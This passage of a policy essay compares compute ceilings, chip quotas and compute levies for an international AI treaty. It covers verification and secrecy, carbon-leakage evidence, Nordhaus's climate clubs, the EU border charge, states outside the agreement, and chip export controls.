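Cooper's claim holds in one respect, because a levy tolerates measurement errors better than a quota does. The web page *Compliance*, whose writers favour a carbon price, gives an example that also works for compute. A state would use 100 units without a treaty, and either a quota of 85 units or a levy of $30 a unit should cut that by 15. Suppose inspectors could undercount compute by 11% and overcount revenue by 20%. Under the quota, the state could use 95.5 units and still pass, because inspectors would count only 85. Under the levy, inspectors divide revenue by compute to find the rate,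 so a state that charged $22.25 would seem to charge $30 if both errors were in its favour. If the cut in compute use shrank in proportion to the levy, the state's firms would use about 89 units. The levy would therefore achieve about 11 of the intended 15 units of cuts, and the quota fewer than five.

This advantage disappears if the state hides whole data centres, because inspectors would miss both the computing and the unpaid levy, and the ratio would still be $30. It also disappears if the state refunds the money. To rule that out, inspectors would have to audit subsidies, including contracts that defence ministries keep secret. Tirole preferred permits partly because they avoid this problem. *Compliance* replies that governments find large payments hard to hide. But governments announce many data-centre subsidies openly.

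### A levy on chip sales

Cooper wanted to collect the carbon tax where fuel passes through a few points, such as refineries and pipelines. For AI, governments could collect a levy on each advanced chip as it leaves the factory. A levy of $3,500 on a chip that runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours, comes to ten cents an hour. Inspectors would check the books of a few manufacturers against those of their suppliers, without having to meter data centres. Outsiders can already estimate chip shipments well. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Google uses many of these itself, so the levy would have to apply when a chip left the factory, whether or not anyone sold it.

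Smuggling would hardly affect a levy on chip sales, because smugglers mostly obtained their chips from people who had bought them legally and would already have paid the levy. Under a national quota, the same chips would make each country's count unreliable.

The hard part is deciding who gets the revenue. A common levy should leave it with the country whose firms use the chips, but a charge at the factory would give it to the few countries that make them. Cooper foresaw the same dispute over oil, where producers would want to collect the tax and consumers would refuse to pay it to them. He proposed charging fuel when it entered a country and exempting exports. For chips, this would bring back the smuggling problem, because customs records do not always agree. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports,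 according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Manufacturers could instead collect the charge and pass it to the buyer's government, but someone would have to identify the final buyer.

Existing chips would escape the charge, but if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would provide only 30% of it after one year and 9% after two. Chinese chips are a more lasting problem. The other parties could check Nvidia's figures against those of TSMC and the memory makers, but they would need access to factories in China to check Huawei's.

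A levy on chip sales would also charge a hospital and a laboratory the same amount for the same chip, and it would give owners no reason to use the chip less once they had paid. It would be easy to check that firms had paid the levy, but harder to check whether governments had offset it by subsidising purchases.

### Secrets and missed violations

The four instruments differ in what a cheat would hide and in what honest states would have to reveal.

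| | Run ceiling | Quota on chips held | Levy on use | Levy on chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat would hide | One large training run | Chips | Running hours, refunds | Factory output, refunds |
| Whom others must trust | Inspectors and monitors inside data centres | Inspectors and chip makers | Tax offices, meters and auditors | A few chip makers and auditors |
| Secrets at risk | Training methods, military work | Size and place of each site | How busy each site is, public contracts | Production figures, public contracts |

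Fear of exposing secrets could limit compute checks more than the technology does. Daley warns that an inspector who checks training runs might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which sites serve its armed forces. Better software would let inspectors learn more from the same records, including old ones. A state that feared this would restrict access, making other states less certain of its compliance and leading their politicians to demand more. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to test monitoring systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took them two decades.

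A levy on chip sales would reveal far less, since chip makers already publish some of their sales. The subsidy audit could be more sensitive, because governments would have to show outsiders their contracts with AI companies. China might also object to publishing Huawei's output, which American officials would use to judge how well their export controls were working.

The consequences of small violations also depend on the form of the agreement. Suppose inspectors miss one chip in every thousand, or about 20,000 worldwide, and each is as fast as an H100. Under a levy, governments lose a thousandth of the revenue, and the world gets slightly more computing than it should. Under a quota the effect is similar, unless one state holds all the missing chips. Under a run ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could exceed the limit in 14 hours. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ they would need about 19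 months, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers time to find them. A levy still works despite missed violations, partly because it would allow such a run anyway, as long as the laboratory paid.

One state's cheating can also spread under a tradable quota. Jon Hovi and Bjart Holtsmark, whom *Compliance* quotes, point out that if a few countries sell more permits than they are entitled to, the buyers can legally exceed their own limits. By contrast, if one country fails to collect a tax, the others still owe theirs.

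States could also use a levy on chip sales to prepare for a cap. To collect it, they would need a register of every new chip and its buyer, which inspectors would also need first to enforce a ceiling or a quota. States could build the register without letting anyone into a data centre, and the longer they kept it, the fewer untracked chips they would have to find if they later agreed on a limit.

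## States that stay outside

Inspectors can count chips and read tax records only in states that agree to admit them. An agreement also has to work when some states refuse to sign, and those states can undo some of what its members achieve.

Suppose the world uses 100 units of compute and the members of an agreement use 90, about the combined share of the United States and China on the higher estimates. The members cut their use to 60 units. Some of the lost work moves to non-members, whose use rises from 10 units to 22. The leakage rate is the non-members' increase divided by the members' cut, which here is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. World compute falls by 18 units instead of 30. At a rate above 100%, the agreement would increase the world total.

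AI work can shift to countries outside the agreement even if no firm moves. When some countries burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. The same effect could be strong for chips. If factories are already running at full capacity and a levy makes members' firms buy a million fewer chips a year, chipmakers can lower the price until outsiders buy them.

### What carbon policy has moved abroad

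Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for leakage after the Kyoto Protocol. They calculated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that 40 countries traded in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, including emissions from the exporters' suppliers, such as power stations. They then compared trade between pairs of countries with and without targets, allowing for changes within a single country in a particular year, such as a recession.

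Having a Kyoto target raised the amount of carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%, and made each unit of those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood. Converting the 8% rise into a leakage rate would also require knowing how much the targets cut emissions at home, and estimates of that range from zero to about 7%.

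An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates leakage rates for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate is about 3%, but the mean is 14% because metals and small open economies have much higher rates. Carbon taxes and permit markets increased both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity, while subsidies for cleaner technology tended to reduce their carbon intensity.

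Forecasts of leakage are higher. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found rates from −8% to 90% in 25 modelling studies, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means emissions outside the scheme fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread. The estimated rate fell by nearly five points for each extra ten percentage points of world emissions inside the scheme. They cite one model in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts.

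Studies of leakage after carbon pricing began are more mixed. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) suggests why many found little leakage: carbon prices were low, and the EU gave exposed industries free permits. A treaty that charged a high levy on all computing would have neither the low price nor the free permits. In the short run, laboratories could move only as much work as existing foreign data centres could take. Over several years they could build new ones, and a trained model, unlike steel, costs almost nothing to ship.

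### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a remedy in which members charge at least an agreed carbon price and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining makes it richer. He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton.

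| Tariff on non-members | US net gain if it joins | US net gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year |
| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year |

With no tariff, the United States does better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. With a 4% tariff, it gains $44.1 billion a year by joining. Most of the change comes from the tariffs it would collect from the remaining outsiders. In the model, a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, so the club does not rely on members' goodwill to punish outsiders.

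Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of target carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. A 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains at $25 a ton, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because many preferred to pay it. With mid-range tariffs, the average world carbon price was lower when the target was $100 than when it was $50.

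These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) models energy markets and trade in more detail and finds that a much harsher penalty is needed. Its best club has a carbon tax of $110 a ton and a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. That club still leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, which would lose so much from a tax that high that no tariff on their goods would bring them in.

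He also tried replacing the general tariff with one on the carbon emitted in making imports. Typical goods account for only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of value, so a charge of $110 a ton adds about three cents per dollar. The club would have to charge $1,250 a ton at the border to punish outsiders as hard as the 50% tariff does.

An AI club would have the same difficulty. A border charge on AI services might be large compared with their price, but most states export hardly any, so only a tariff on their other goods would give them a reason to sign. The club also depends on the large economies being members. In the shipping talks, the largest economy threatened tariffs and port fees against countries that supported a carbon price. As Gordon points out, the tariffs also wouldn't stop members from cancelling the levy with subsidies.

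### The EU's charge at the border

The EU built the first working carbon charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to prevent leakage rather than to recruit members. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must buy certificates for the emissions from producing them, at a price tied to EU permits. If a ton of steel caused two tons of emissions and certificates cost €80 per ton of emissions, the full charge would be €160. It would fall to €120 if the steelmaker had already paid €20 per ton of emissions at home. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reported in November that Turkey's new permit market qualifies for this deduction. A government therefore loses nothing by taxing its own exporters, since the money would otherwise go to Brussels.

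From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They have owed the charge since 1 January 2026, though it starts small and rises to its full size in 2034. Nobody has paid yet, because certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). In the first six days of 2026, importers declared 1.66 million tons of goods, 98% of it iron and steel (Argus, *CBAM 'successfully' in force since start of year*, 2026). Analysts at S&P Global found no strong sign that firms had rushed goods in beforehand, and thought it too early to see an effect on trade.

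The reporting phase alone may have changed some behaviour. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026) matches the export records of Indian steel firms with estimates of their emissions. Firms with high emissions sold significantly less to the EU during the reporting phase, while cleaner firms maintained their sales.

That is what the EU wanted, but it does not show that anyone made steel more cleanly. The dirtier steel may have gone to other buyers, which economists call resource shuffling. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, estimates that Indian steel exporters would owe €762 million in 2034 at national average emissions, and much less if they chose which plants supplied Europe. Argus expects one relatively clean plant at Hazira to supply a growing share of India's flat steel exports to the EU. The plant can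 make 8.6 million tons a year, and those exports were 2.6 million tons in 2025.

On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give the European Commission more power against shuffling. They also agreed to extend the charge to 417 products made from the covered metals from 2028, because firms could avoid it by finishing goods abroad (Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). Makers of cars and farm machinery object that they lack reliable data for products with many parts, and that the EU's default figures may overstate their emissions.

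### When one outsider is enough

Every ton of carbon does about the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a climate agreement with 40% leakage still achieves 60% of its aim. The same arithmetic applies to AI if harm grows with total compute, but not if the danger comes from a single system. In an essay on states that refuse its proposed agreement, MIRI's governance team argues that one reckless project outside could cancel every member's sacrifices.

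The leakage rate would then be a poor guide to the danger. If the 100 units in the opening example stand for 20 million H100-class chips, roughly the world's stock, then half a unit is 100,000 chips. If only that half unit moved abroad, the leakage rate would be under 2%, which is low by the standards of climate policy, but those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Leakage of 40% might add almost nothing to the danger if it consisted of translation services and video filters spread over thousands of firms.

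Negotiators would do better to ask how likely outsiders are to build a dangerous system, and how carefully they would build it. Suppose that without a treaty there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 10% chance that the builder loses control, so the chance of disaster is 8%. A treaty stops its members, and the chance that anyone builds it falls to 40%. If the outsiders are three times as likely to lose control, the chance of disaster rises to 12%. In this example, the treaty would reduce the risk only if it brought the chance that outsiders build superintelligence below about 27%. MIRI itself raises this problem, since an incomplete agreement slows the most cautious developers while the others continue.

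Nordhaus's club model assumes that each extra ton of emissions does the same harm, and he notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different design problems, so the model does not settle what to do in this case. The smallpox campaign is a closer precedent than climate policy. Every country remained at risk until the last one had stopped the disease, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Similarly, members of an AI agreement could gain more by paying an outsider's inspection costs than by cutting their own computing further. But an outsider that understood this could demand a high price.

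### What moves under a levy and under a cap

A levy drives away work that is barely profitable. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on compute under a 20% levy would save $200 million by moving to a state with no levy. If the members put a matching charge on AI services from that state, and their residents buy 60% of what the laboratory sells, it would pay $120 million and save only $80 million, which may not cover the cost of moving. If the laboratory is based in a member state, its home government could collect the full $200 million, as under the minimum tax on profits.

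Members could collect the border charge as the EU collects value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services, who must register and pay it on sales to European consumers. Value-added tax can be calculated from the price of a subscription alone, but a compute charge would depend on how many operations went into training and running the model, which a foreign laboratory might refuse to disclose. Members could then assume a high default figure, as the EU does for steel without verified data.

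Companies in states outside the agreement could also reduce their border charges by choosing which AI models they sell to members. A company might serve European customers with a small, well-documented model while training a far larger one for its own government, and the charge would apply only to the small one. There would be no charge if the developer gave its model away.

A ceiling on individual training runs leaves ordinary work alone, so it would probably cause very little leakage as economists measure it. But the few projects that want to exceed the ceiling have the most reason to leave, and they are the ones the treaty is meant to stop. A charge on their services, or the loss of market access under a certification system, would not deter a laboratory that expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its customers. Members would have to deny it chips and rented computing. Under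 a national quota, a state that had used up its allowance would lose both ordinary work and these projects.

The lower the ceiling, the more completely the coalition must deny chips to outside states. Export controls might stop most countries from getting the 100,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but they could hardly stop them from getting the 1,000 that would be enough for 10²⁴. A coalition with a low ceiling would therefore also depend on spies, inspections and threats.

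### Chips and clouds as levers

Chips are easier to withhold from outside states than oil or steel, because a few firms in a few countries make every essential part. The United States already takes advantage of this to limit China's access. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

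Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where American officials fear diversion, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the US (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

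The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, cloud controls can slow a leading laboratory.

On 16 October China's government proposed its own export limits on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already published. A Chinese company could therefore still sell AI services to a state that rejected a treaty, and anyone there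 could download the models already released.

Both governments aim these controls at foreign rivals and put no limit on themselves. A treaty coalition would have to base the rules on conduct rather than nationality. In MIRI's proposal, members halt dangerous development at home and refuse to send chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They also check who rents the chips they keep, and forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere. That last rule targets laboratories in member states that move their staff abroad. MIRI considers such moves a serious danger because so few researchers can advance the most capable systems.

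MIRI would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, partly because careless foreign firms could otherwise undercut members' firms, which would then lobby against the treaty. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work. Each state that stays out would need to be monitored, and the largest members would bear most of the early cost. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for using sanctions and sabotage against outsiders, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

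MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out and not be replaced. Better algorithms could more than make up for these losses. If a fifth of an outsider's chips failed each year while the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds, the remaining chips could do 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much useful work as the year before. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but such a state could also copy others' published methods.

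### Does denial build up rivals?

The main objection to export controls is that they push the targeted country to replace its foreign suppliers. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's. If it can't buy them, Huawei gains a guaranteed market, money for research and thousands of engineers who adapt their software to its chips. Later controls then have less effect, because fewer customers need the foreign chips.

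One sign of this adaptation came in December 2026, when DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). But running a finished model is easier than training a new one across tens of thousands of chips. According to the estimate Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and MIRI describes Chinese progress in copying each step of the supply chain as slow. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before Washington imposed the controls, so this evidence does not show how far Huawei would have come without them.

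Chips equal to 4% of Nvidia's annual sales may be enough to defeat a low compute cap. If Nvidia sells 10 million H100-equivalents a year, 4% is 400,000, which in one place could complete 10²⁷ operations in about a month. Export controls that hold a rival to that number succeed for an American government that wants to stay ahead, but fail for a coalition that wants nobody to make such a run.

The objection is therefore strongest against a coalition that leaves China out. If China joined, the most advanced alternative to the American supply chain would be inside the agreement, and any other state would start from much further behind. China would want something in return for closing off that alternative. A guaranteed supply of foreign chips could serve, and it would also weaken China's reason to build up Huawei. But the longer the United States denies China chips before any treaty, the less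 that guarantee will be worth.
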